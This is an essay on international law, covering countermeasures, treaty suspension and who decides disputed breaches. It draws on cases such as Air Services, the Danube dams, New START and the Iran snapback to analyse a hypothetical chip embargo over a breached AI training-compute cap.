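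France had also argued that a state should not retaliate while negotiations are still possible. The tribunal disagreed, particularly where the retaliating state offers a faster way to settle the dispute, as the United States had. It advised that a countermeasure should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

France had accepted arbitration in principle on 13 May, before the regulator ordered any flights to stop, so the threat against Air France was not needed to persuade France to arbitrate. The threat may have sped up the settlement, which came within six weeks.

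The next major case went against the state that retaliated. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its part of the work in 1989, citing environmental concerns, and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia responded by building a substitute dam on its own territory. From October 1992 it diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water into its own canal and returned it downstream.

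In the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice agreed with Slovakia, which had inherited the project from Czechoslovakia, that Hungary had broken the treaty first. Czechoslovakia had also repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work. The Court still held, by ten votes to five, that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was unlawful, because it was disproportionate. Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of a shared river, deprived Hungary of a fair share of the water and caused continuing damage to the wetlands on the Hungarian side. In judging proportionality, the Court considered what kind of right Hungary had lost and did not try to compare the two countries' injuries in money.

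Judge Vereshchetin, one of the five dissenters, thought Czechoslovakia was fully entitled to operate the dam for as long as Hungary persisted in its breach (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin*, 1997). Slovakia had offered this defence only as a fallback to its main argument, which was that the new dam carried out the old treaty as closely as Hungary's refusal allowed.

The court also distinguished preparing a wrongful act from committing one. Building the substitute dam was lawful, and Czechoslovakia broke the law only when it diverted the water. By the same reasoning, a state does not breach a cap on training compute merely by building a data centre large enough to exceed it, so other states may not yet take countermeasures.

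### Suspending the treaty itself

Suspending a treaty temporarily releases both states from the duties the suspension covers, whereas a countermeasure leaves them bound by the treaty. The rules for suspension are in Articles 60 and 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, although it accepts many of its provisions as customary law. The International Court of Justice has treated Article 60 as largely customary.

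If a treaty has two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend or terminate it. If it has more, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or terminate it, either for the offender alone or for everyone. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party can suspend the treaty with respect to itself if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party" as regards further performance.

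A disarmament treaty is the standard example. If five states give up a weapon and one secretly rebuilds it, the other four are all exposed, even if the cheat is targeting only one of them. Letting the targeted state rearm while holding the other three to their promises would make little sense. Article 42 of the 2001 articles uses nearly the same test to decide when every party to a treaty counts as injured.

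Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend must notify the other parties in writing, explain its reasons and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, it may suspend. If one does object, the parties must seek a solution by peaceful means. If they find none within twelve months, the Convention allows either side to start conciliation, in which a commission hears the dispute and makes non-binding recommendations.

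Hungary tried this route in the Danube case. On 19 May 1992 it gave notice that it would terminate the 1977 treaty six days later, partly because of the substitute dam. The court held that the notice had no legal effect. Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted any water, so the breach Hungary complained of had not yet happened, and Hungary had brought the situation about by its own earlier breach. The court also held that only a material breach of the treaty itself justifies ending it. A breach of some other rule of international law may justify countermeasures, but not termination.

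### The United States, Russia and New START

The most useful recent example comes from nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia both claimed legal grounds for withholding what they had promised under New START. The 2010 treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each could inspect the other up to eighteen times a year, and they exchanged data twice a year and regularly notified each other of weapons movements. A joint commission dealt with problems but could not impose a ruling.

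*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, a 2023 article in the American Journal of International Law, describes how cooperation under the treaty broke down. The two countries had agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States asked to inspect a Russian site in August 2022, Russia "temporarily" exempted all its facilities, arguing that US travel and visa restrictions stopped its own inspectors from flying. That November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission four days before it was due to start. The US State Department concluded in January 2023 that Russia had broken the treaty on both counts.

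Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Russian Foreign Ministry invoked both a material breach by the United States and a "fundamental change of circumstances", a separate ground for leaving a treaty. As evidence of the change, it accused the United States of trying to harm Russia in every sphere and region of the world, far beyond the conflict in Ukraine. The ministry promised to keep to the numerical limits and to continue notifying the United States of missile launches. According to *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023), Putin's terms for resuming the treaty included an end to US support for Ukraine.

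Washington replied that Russia's suspension was legally invalid, so Russia was still bound and every missed notification was another breach. The United States could have suspended the treaty too, but instead took the countermeasures listed in the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). On 30 March 2023 it withheld its twice-yearly data. From 1 June it also stopped sending notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers, revoked Russian inspectors' visas, and withheld telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight. It continued to observe the warhead limit and, under two older agreements, to give notice of missile launches and major exercises.

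The fact sheet follows the 2001 articles almost point by point. It describes the measures as proportionate, reversible and meant to induce Russia to return to compliance, and it records that the United States notified Russia in advance and offered to reverse them. Two other US statements fit the articles less well. The State Department maintained that the treaty did not require either side to hand over telemetry without an agreement on how many launches to cover. If so, withholding telemetry broke no obligation and was not a countermeasure. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan defended the June measures as a way to deny Russia the benefits of a treaty it would not obey, which is closer to the reasoning behind suspending a treaty than to inducing compliance.

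The measures did not bring Russia back. A State Department official told reporters that Moscow had "refused to change their current course" when the two sides met shortly before the June measures, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. A later brief by Deep Cuts, a commission of American, German and Russian experts, warned that without inspections and notifications, each side would gradually lose confidence that the other was keeping to the warhead limit. Russia was already close to that limit. In its last declaration, in September 2022, it had reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit.

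The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the single extension it allowed. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump never formally answered, and Russia then declared that neither side was bound, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump complained that the treaty was being "grossly violated" and called for a better one, in a post quoted in NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). Six months later the two governments were holding no talks on the subject, a source told the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ for *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On 19 November they and China announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement included no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia,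 U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

This case does not show that countermeasures never work. Russia was fighting a war and wanted the United States to stop arming its opponent, which mattered more to it than any amount of missile data. The US measures were also weak because they mirrored Russia's breach. Mirroring made them easy to defend as proportionate, but it meant withholding information that Russia had already shown it could do without.

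### Can A justify its embargo?

A chip embargo would hurt B more but is harder to justify. Suppose everyone now accepts that "training" includes generating the training data. By that definition, B used 1.4×10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the cap of 10^25, so its breach is proved.

A still has to show that it is an injured state. Its stronger argument is that the cap works like a disarmament treaty, since A and C hold back their own developers only because B does the same. It could also argue that the breach specially affects it, but B's model threatens C just as much. A court would probably accept the disarmament argument for a cap meant to prevent a dangerous race. If it did not, A would be enforcing a rule on behalf of others, which would put it in a more doubtful position.

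The aim is hard to achieve because B has finished training. Under Article 14 of the 2001 articles, a completed act is not a continuing breach merely because its effects last, so B can say it has nothing left to stop. A may still demand reparation and, if the circumstances call for it, a guarantee that B won't repeat the breach. Deleting the model would come closest to restoring the earlier situation, but although monitors can watch B erase one copy, they would struggle to prove that no other exists. A might settle for less, such as having B withdraw the model from use and count generated data in every future run. A has to tell B what it wants, because an embargo with no stated way out looks like punishment. An embargo also looks like punishment if A's trade minister praises it for keeping A's companies ahead.

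The embargo must also be directed at B alone. If A cuts off data centres in C because they rent computing power to B, it breaks its promise to C, and B's breach does not excuse that. A cannot respond in kind by training its own model at 1.4×10^25 FLOP as a countermeasure against B, because it promised C as well as B to keep to the cap. Training a model is also much harder to reverse than a halt in sales.

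Article 50 poses few problems for an embargo, which involves no force, though A would be wise to exempt chips for medical equipment. But a countermeasure probably would not excuse a breach of WTO rules, because the Commission treats the WTO's own retaliation procedure as a special rule that takes priority. A might therefore be fully justified under the AI treaty and still need the security exception in trade law.

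A is most likely to fail the proportionality requirement. B exceeded the cap by 4×10^24 FLOP. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for a large training run. The excess then equals roughly three months of work by 1,300 chips. A total embargo could withhold hundreds of thousands of chips, most of which B would have used lawfully.

A would reply with the Air Services award, in which the arbitrators weighed the principle at stake as well as the losses. If one party can ignore the cap, the whole agreement may collapse. That is a good argument for a penalty larger than the excess, but not for an unlimited one. The Danube ruling threatens A less than it first appears to, because A's chips, unlike the river, are not a shared resource, and B's only claim to them comes from the treaty. Even so, A would be safer if it began with the most advanced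 chips, or with a fixed share of sales, and widened the embargo only if B refused to comply.

Before it stops sales, A must demand that B comply, give notice and offer talks. The exception for urgency should let A briefly hold shipments while it takes these steps. Otherwise B could use the warning to stockpile chips, much as a government might empty its bank accounts before a freeze, and A cannot recall chips already delivered. The treaty provides no tribunal, so no pending case would stop the embargo. If A and B later set one up, A would have to suspend the embargo once the arbitrators could act, provided the breach was over and B cooperated.

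A must resume sales when B has done what the law requires. A can easily restart deliveries, but it can't undo the year that B's developers spent without new hardware. The articles require reversibility only as far as possible, so this lost time alone would not make the embargo unlawful, but it is a reason to keep the embargo short.

Suspending the treaty would free A from most of these tests, including the requirement to aim at compliance. The breach is probably material, because the cap is the treaty's central provision. B would argue that exceeding the cap by 40 per cent, when its wording is unclear, hardly destroys the treaty's purpose. A and C could suspend the treaty together, or A could act alone if a court accepted the comparison with disarmament. A could also suspend only its promise to sell chips and leave the rest in force.

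But A would have to wait three months unless it could show special urgency. B would almost certainly object, which would lead to negotiations and perhaps conciliation, and it is debatable whether A could stop sales in the meantime. If A suspended the whole treaty, it would no longer be bound by the cap, but B would no longer have to comply or give A's monitors access. A would have cut off B's supply of chips, but it could no longer monitor how B used the ones it already had.

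## Who decides whether a disputed term was broken?

A's embargo is a lawful countermeasure only if "training" includes generating the training data, and B has never accepted that it does. No tribunal can settle the question, so A has to rely on its own reading, and under the rule on countermeasures A bears the risk that this reading is wrong.

The Air Services arbitrators made that risk sound smaller when they wrote that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation". The International Law Commission (2007), in the commentary on its 2001 articles, warns against reading this as permission to act on any sincere belief. The arbitrators had found that France was in breach, so they never decided whether a mistaken American belief would have been enough.

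The Commission's rule holds a government responsible if it imposes an embargo after misreading the agreement, even if the text was unclear and the government read it carefully. That is hard on the government, but under the opposite rule the target would have to put up with an embargo it had done nothing to deserve because another government had made an honest mistake.

A court would interpret the cap under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, considering the ordinary meaning of the words in their context, the treaty's purpose and how the parties have applied the treaty since. B probably has the stronger argument on ordinary meaning and A on purpose, so neither can be confident of winning.

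Suppose A stops selling chips in March, and in April B responds by sending A's monitors home. A believes B has now broken the treaty twice, while B believes A has been in breach since March. Each government will see the other's latest step as a new violation that justifies a stronger response. If they later agree to arbitration and B wins, A owes reparation for the whole period, including the months when it honestly believed it was enforcing the treaty.

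If A and B never agree to arbitration, nobody will order A to pay compensation. B may then retaliate, or C and others may decide that A is the offender and stop cooperating with it. The same rule applies to large and small states, but a large state that makes most of the world's advanced chips can withstand these consequences more easily than a small one can.

A could limit its risk by beginning with retorsion, which stays lawful even if A is wrong about the treaty, or by delaying shipments instead of cancelling them. It could also offer arbitration, as the United States did the day after French police surrounded the Pan Am plane. A risks little by offering if it believes its own reading, and B's reply would give C some evidence of which government is sincere.

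### Why the obvious judges may be unable to rule

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions only after it finds a threat to peace, and its members may not consider a model that used 40 per cent too much computing power to be one. If B were the United States or China, it could also veto the sanctions, because the UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on sanctions. B would be almost as safe if it were a close ally of a permanent member. The veto can even protect a state that has lost in court. After the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

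The ICJ is better suited to interpreting a treaty, but it needs the consent of the states involved. They can give it by special agreement for a single case, through a clause in a treaty, or in a general declaration that covers disputes with other states that have made one. The United States withdrew its general declaration in 1985, during the Nicaragua case, and China has none. A dispute between them over AI could therefore reach the court only through a treaty clause or a special agreement.

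Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, found relatively few attempts to take weapons disputes to the International Court of Justice and suspected that governments were missing an opportunity. In 2014 the Marshall Islands accused nine nuclear-armed states there of failing to pursue disarmament. Only three of them (the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan) had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The court dismissed those three cases in 2016 because the Marshall Islands had not shown that a dispute existed before it sued. A government that might one day sue over a compute cap should therefore tell the other side early and plainly how it interprets the cap.

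A judgment usually takes years, and B could train several more models in the meantime. But the court can order temporary measures within weeks, and the International Law Commission considers such orders roughly equivalent to countermeasures as a way of protecting a state's rights. The UN General Assembly can also ask the court for an advisory opinion without A's or B's consent. The opinion would not bind either of them, but whichever one it went against would find it harder to win C over.

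A treaty can also leave the decision to its own council or conference, but if that body needs consensus, the accused state can block any finding. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories and called a formal meeting of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. The meeting ended without agreement on whether the accused governments had answered the charge. Russia then proposed a Security Council investigation, but only Russia and China voted for it.

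The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can decide by majority whether a term was broken. *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*, a course chapter from nonproliferation-elearning.eu, describes how they used this power in Syria's case. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN-backed team that identified those responsible for chemical attacks there, so the parties voted to create their own team. By early 2025 it had blamed the Syrian government for five attacks. The parties also suspended some of Syria's membership rights and recommended restrictions on trade in certain chemicals. These penalties were modest, and inspectors still considered Syria's declarations incomplete when the Assad government fell at the end of 2024.

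Drafters of an AI treaty with an Executive Council, such as one proposed in 2025, face the same choice of voting rule. Requiring consensus would let B block a finding against it, but if a majority is enough, the United States and China may decide not to join.

### Can a state avoid a judge by calling its penalty a countermeasure?

In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut ties with Qatar and closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. In October Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. States that join the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, agree to let this council decide any dispute over the treaty's interpretation or application that they cannot settle by negotiation. The loser may appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). A government may not vote on its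 own dispute, so it cannot veto a ruling against itself.

The four governments argued that the council had no jurisdiction. They said the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged breaches of its counter-terrorism duties and of the Riyadh Agreements, a set of regional undertakings. They described the airspace closures as countermeasures against those breaches and argued that an aviation body could not judge whether Qatar had committed them. The council rejected the objection in June 2018, and the four governments appealed.

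In 2020 the ICJ unanimously rejected the appeals by the states that had closed their airspace to Qatar, and upheld the ICAO Council's jurisdiction by fifteen votes to one, according to ASIL. The court found that the disagreement was about the Chicago Convention, even though it was part of a larger quarrel. The claim that the closures were countermeasures was a defence, which the council could consider when it decided who was right. The court repeated its reasoning from a 1972 case between India and Pakistan that if a party could remove a body's jurisdiction by the way it framed its defence, the parties would control that jurisdiction themselves.

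The court also had no objection to the council examining matters outside aviation if deciding an aviation dispute required it. One judge, Gevorgian, agreed that the countermeasures argument was a defence but questioned whether the council should address unrelated subjects (*Declaration of Judge Gevorgian*). His concern is reasonable, since the council is made up of government representatives who deal mostly with air transport.

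If an AI treaty sent disputes to a tribunal, A could not avoid the tribunal by calling the embargo a countermeasure. Suspending the treaty would not work either, because a clause on settling disputes survives the suspension. The court pointed out in 1972 that one purpose of such a clause may be to let a tribunal decide whether a suspension is valid.

The judgment may also help B if the AI treaty names no tribunal. Suppose the embargo also breaks an investment agreement under which both states have accepted arbitration. B could sue under that agreement, A would argue in defence that B had breached the cap, and the arbitrators might have to decide what "training" means. This route is uncertain. For example, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to settle a dispute about another treaty when Mexico defended its tax on soft drinks.

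A body with jurisdiction over a dispute may never rule on it, and a state may not obey the ruling if it does. Qatar and its neighbours restored relations in January 2021, before the ICAO Council had decided who was right. In May 2025, in a different case, the council found Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and it appealed to the ICJ that September.

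### The Iran snapback

The Iran nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, provides the closest test of an enforcement clause without an agreed judge. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The deal was a political commitment, but the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) gave it legal consequences. The resolution set terms for ending seven earlier resolutions on Iran and was itself due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption.

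The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal knew that Russia or China might veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back, so they wrote a procedure that no veto could block. A participant that believes Iran to be in "significant non-performance" may notify the Security Council, which then has thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it adopts none, the old sanctions return, so any permanent member can restore them by vetoing the resolution.

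Under the resolution, the complaining state only has to believe there is a breach, and does not have to prove it to anyone. This is much more generous to the complaining state than the rule on countermeasures, and it removes the question A and B are stuck on. But the resolution does not specify who decides whether a government still counts as a participant, or whether it has taken the right steps before notifying the Council.

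The first problem arose in 2020, after the United States had left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. On 14 August 2020 it asked the UN Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was due to end that October, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council under the snapback procedure. The United States argued that it could still use the procedure because Resolution 2231 listed it by name as a participant and nobody had amended the list.

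Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected. Britain, France and Germany shared many US concerns about Iran but said a state could not be a participant in a deal it had left. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, cited a 1971 ICJ opinion that a party which disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. Indonesia, which presided over the Council in August, and Niger, which presided in September, both refused to start the procedure.

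The United States declared the sanctions restored on 19 September anyway. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he could not act while it was uncertain whether the process had begun, and the UN did nothing. The United States had a respectable argument from the text, but almost no one else accepted it. Few governments treated the sanctions as back in force, and the Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

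The E3 had never left the deal, so that objection did not apply to them in 2025. On 28 August, their UN envoys sent the Council a notification from the three foreign ministers (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*). It cited inspectors' findings that Iran held 8,413 kg of enriched uranium in gas form, against a limit of 300 kg. About 409 kg of it was enriched to up to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent. The ministers saw no credible civilian reason for this. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran took steps to meet their most immediate concerns, but Iran had not.

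Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) noted that China and Russia proposed extending the deal and the resolution to 18 April 2026. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Four members voted in favour and nine against, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later the Chinese and Russian proposal also won only four votes. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September, although Russia, China and Iran say they did not.

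### Two accounts of one resolution

Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025) appeared the day after the notification. The *Iran-China-Russia Joint Letter to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) followed four days later and disputed the E3's move on legal and procedural grounds. Iran, China and Russia have made three main arguments.

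Iran and Russia say that the E3 lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves. Iran accused them of "chronic non-compliance" and concluded that they had no legal standing. Russia told the Council in March 2026 that the E3 and the United States had "stripped themselves of the right" to use the snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. The accusation has some basis, because in October 2023 the E3 kept sanctions that the deal had scheduled for removal. The E3 considered this a justified response to Iran's violations, and in their 2025 letter they maintained that they had always upheld their commitments. Iran says it exceeded the limits because the United States had left the deal and restored its sanctions.

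This is a stronger form of the argument the E3 had used against Washington in 2020. The argument applies more easily to a government that has announced its departure than to one that has stayed in and may have broken some of its promises. If any alleged breach took away a participant's rights, hardly any participant could ever have used the clause.

The second argument is about procedure. Under the deal, a complaint goes to a commission of the participants and may then go to their foreign ministers, before a state takes it to the Council. The E3 referred Iran's violations to the commission on 14 January 2020, and the EU's coordinator publicly acknowledged this the same day. The participants extended the time limits and met several times that year, including once at ministerial level. Russia and China deny that the E3 validly started the process, and Iran says it had a complaint of its own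 under the same procedure. The resolution does not expressly require a state to finish the process first, though under the deal the state is expected to describe its efforts to do so. The E3 seem to have the better case on this point, given more than five years of talks, but nobody formally closed the procedure.

The third argument is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry removed the dispute from the Council's agenda. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated this in September 2026, according to Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*. The argument holds only if the snapback failed, because under paragraph 12 a completed snapback cancels several other paragraphs, including the one that sets the expiry date. Each side's position is therefore internally consistent.

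The E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* relies on paragraph 12 and says the three countries followed the procedure "to the letter". It also invokes Article 25 of the UN Charter, which requires members to carry out the Council's decisions. The E3 treat the nine votes against continued relief as proof that most of the Council wanted the sanctions back. The votes show political support, which the United States lacked in 2020, but the Council was not voting on whether the E3 had standing.

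That support probably explains why the UN Secretariat acted differently this time. It notified every member state that the sanctions applied again and put the old committee's website and lists back online. But the Secretariat has no judicial power, and Russia and China did not accept its view. No court has jurisdiction over the whole disagreement, and the Council cannot settle it because its permanent members are split three to two.

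Whether these sanctions are unilateral also depends on which side is right. In the E3's view, a bank in India or Brazil must freeze the listed Iranian assets because the Security Council requires it, but in Russia and China's view, a government that imposes the same freeze is applying a unilateral sanction and needs another legal basis. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said Russia had transferred fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. The United States holds that such a transfer would violate a UN arms embargo, while Russia holds that no such embargo exists.

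### Sanctions without a committee

Under the snapback, no member could veto the return of the sanctions. But administering them requires a committee, a chair and a panel of experts, and the Council still needs Russia's and China's cooperation for these.

The committee that oversees the sanctions was due to report to the Council in March 2026. Russia and China objected to holding the meeting but lost the vote 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. They could not veto the decision because it was procedural. But the committee had no chair and could not work. Pakistan's delegate complained that the quarrel was also holding up appointments to the Council's other committees.

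In April Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the expert panel, according to diplomats quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 10 September the two countries opposed another attempt to revive the committee (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later they vetoed a US resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year. The vote was again 11 to 2, but this time they could veto the decision. Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member.

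On 27 October the Council again had to vote on whether it could discuss Iran, with the same result as in March, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Iran had not changed its position either. In a letter dated 2 December, its chargé d'affaires told Guterres that the Secretary-General had no legal mandate even to report on Resolution 2231, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

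### The inspectors and the missing uranium

Whatever the snapback's legal effect, Iran did not return to its nuclear limits or readmit inspectors to the most important sites. The snapback was not solely responsible, because war had already stopped the inspections. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

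On 9 September 2025, during the thirty-day snapback period, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran declared it void on 20 November, according to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026. The agency's 35-nation board passed a resolution the same day asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium. The return of sanctions probably made the agreement harder to save, but the board's resolution and the fear of further attacks also gave Iran reasons to drop it. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

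Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA is binding, and the agency's board could at least make a finding on compliance. It found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. The referral was largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions, as reported in NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. Iran called the referral political and unlawful.

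By November inspectors had still seen only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Before the strikes, the agency had estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Grossi's remote monitoring had found no sign of rebuilding at the bombed sites, but he told the Council that nothing replaces access.

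The two camps also disagree about who must act first. At the board's November meeting, the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling" and quoted Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Russia, China and Iran replied in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only once the fighting and all threats of renewed attack had ended. Grossi maintains that a state can't unilaterally suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances. An Iranian official might answer that inspectors' reports could help an enemy choose its next targets.

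### Monitoring outside the UN

The United States wants an independent panel of governments to monitor UN sanctions on Iran if the UN cannot. There is a precedent in the sanctions on North Korea, which UN experts monitored for fourteen years until Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in March 2024. The experts had been investigating North Korea's supply of weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine.

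In October 2024 eleven states announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team has no UN mandate and cannot impose penalties. It collects evidence, including its members' intelligence, and publishes reports that governments can use when deciding on their own sanctions. In its first report, published in May 2025, the team estimated that Russian ships had carried up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds from North Korea in 2024.

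Russia cannot veto the team's work, but the team's membership makes its findings easier to dismiss. Its eleven member states are all American allies or close partners, while the UN panel included Russian and Chinese experts. North Korea called the new team unlawful.

France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States could form a similar team for Iran, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026), but its task would be harder. Russia voted for the sanctions on North Korea and its veto ended only the monitoring, so a documented arms shipment is still evidence of a breach. On Iran, Russia could admit to a shipment and deny that any rule forbade it. A monitoring team would help A and B even less. It could confirm that B used 6×10^24 FLOP to generate training data, but B has never denied doing so.

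## May states that were not directly harmed impose penalties too?

Suppose A is right about the cap and B has broken it. C still sells chips to B and can't point to any loss that B's model has caused. If C is nevertheless an *injured state*, meaning one that may treat the breach as its own injury, it can take countermeasures under the same conditions as A. If it isn't, its right to take them is in doubt. A may have the same problem, since it can't point to a loss either.

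### Whom does a broken cap injure?

Article 42 of the 2001 articles treats a state as injured in three situations. The simplest is the breach of a duty owed to that state individually, which can exist even in a treaty with many parties. A's promise to supply B with chips is probably such a duty, so if A's embargo proves unlawful, it injures B but not C. B's duty to observe the cap, by contrast, is owed to A and C together.

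A state also counts as injured if the breach of a shared duty specially affects it. The International Law Commission gives the example of pollution on the high seas that fouls the beaches of a few coastal states. C might qualify if B used its oversized model to break into C's power grid, but B merely having the model does not specially affect any state.

The last situation arises under a disarmament treaty, where each party's restraint depends on the others'. A serious enough breach injures every other party, even one that suffered no measurable damage. If one party to the Antarctic Treaty claimed new territory in Antarctica, for example, all the others could demand that it withdraw the claim. If the cap works this way, A and C are both injured, so neither needs a special right to act for others.

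The comparison suits a treaty meant to stop a race. But the Commission wanted this category to stay narrow and warned that not every breach of such a treaty qualifies. B could challenge the comparison on several facts.

The answer depends partly on the treaty's purpose. The preamble might focus on preventing accidents, on the theory that every very large training run carries its own risk of producing a system nobody can control. In that case, A's restraint still reduces the danger after B has cheated, so the cap looks more like a pollution limit. The Commission notes that environmental duties are not owed on an "all or nothing" basis.

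The size of the breach matters too. By most estimates, OpenAI used more than 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If the treaty let states keep using such older models, B's run of 1.4×10^25 FLOP may have given it little that its rivals lacked. B would find it much harder to play down a run of 10^27 FLOP.

The treaty's membership also matters, because the breach must change the position of *all* the other parties. That is plausible if the parties are three states with large AI companies. In a treaty with eighty parties, most could not reach the cap anyway, so B's breach would hardly affect whether they kept their promise. A could reply that the test also covers the enjoyment of rights under the treaty, and that a country with no AI industry may depend on the cap for its safety more than any other party does. That is a fair reply, but it would widen a category that was meant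 to be narrow.

Finally, if A and C knew of an earlier overrun and carried on as before, B could point to this, and they would struggle to argue that their own restraint depends on everyone else's. A state that stays silent for long enough can also lose its right to complain.

For a three-party treaty to prevent a race, the disarmament argument should succeed if the overrun is serious. It is less clear whether B's 40 per cent overrun is serious enough.

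### What can a party demand if it isn't injured?

The argument is much weaker for a duty to report AI incidents, because if B hides an incident, C can keep reporting its own, and those reports are still useful. Under a treaty between two states, the other party would automatically be injured. Under a treaty with more parties, a state that suffered harm because it got no warning would probably be specially affected, but the other parties would have to rely on Article 48.

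That article covers an *obligation owed to all parties* (*erga omnes partes*), a duty that protects a collective interest and that every party has a legal interest in seeing kept. Any party may demand that the offender stop, guarantee that it won't repeat the breach, and make reparation to the injured state or to those the duty protects, but it can't claim compensation for itself. The International Court of Justice accepted standing on this basis when Belgium sued Senegal under the Convention against Torture and when The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention.

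The line between the two articles is not sharp. The International Law Commission uses nuclear-free-zone treaties as an example under both, so calling an AI cap "arms control" doesn't settle which one applies. The distinction may not matter in a lawsuit, because either article lets a state bring a claim, but it matters a great deal for an embargo, because the 2001 articles expressly allow only injured states to take countermeasures.

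### The question the Commission left open

A *third-party countermeasure* is one taken by a state that is not injured. In 2000 the Commission provisionally adopted a draft article that would have allowed such measures at the request and on behalf of an injured state, or in response to serious breaches of essential obligations to the international community. James Crawford, who led the drafting, wanted governments to have some way to respond to grave breaches without using force.

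Governments were wary of the article. China warned that it could become a pretext for power politics, and Botswana warned that strong states would use it against weaker ones they disliked. Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others*, published in the American Journal of International Law in 2024, count six states in favour, thirteen against and ten cautious. Other lawyers see more support in the same debate, because many of the statements were vague.

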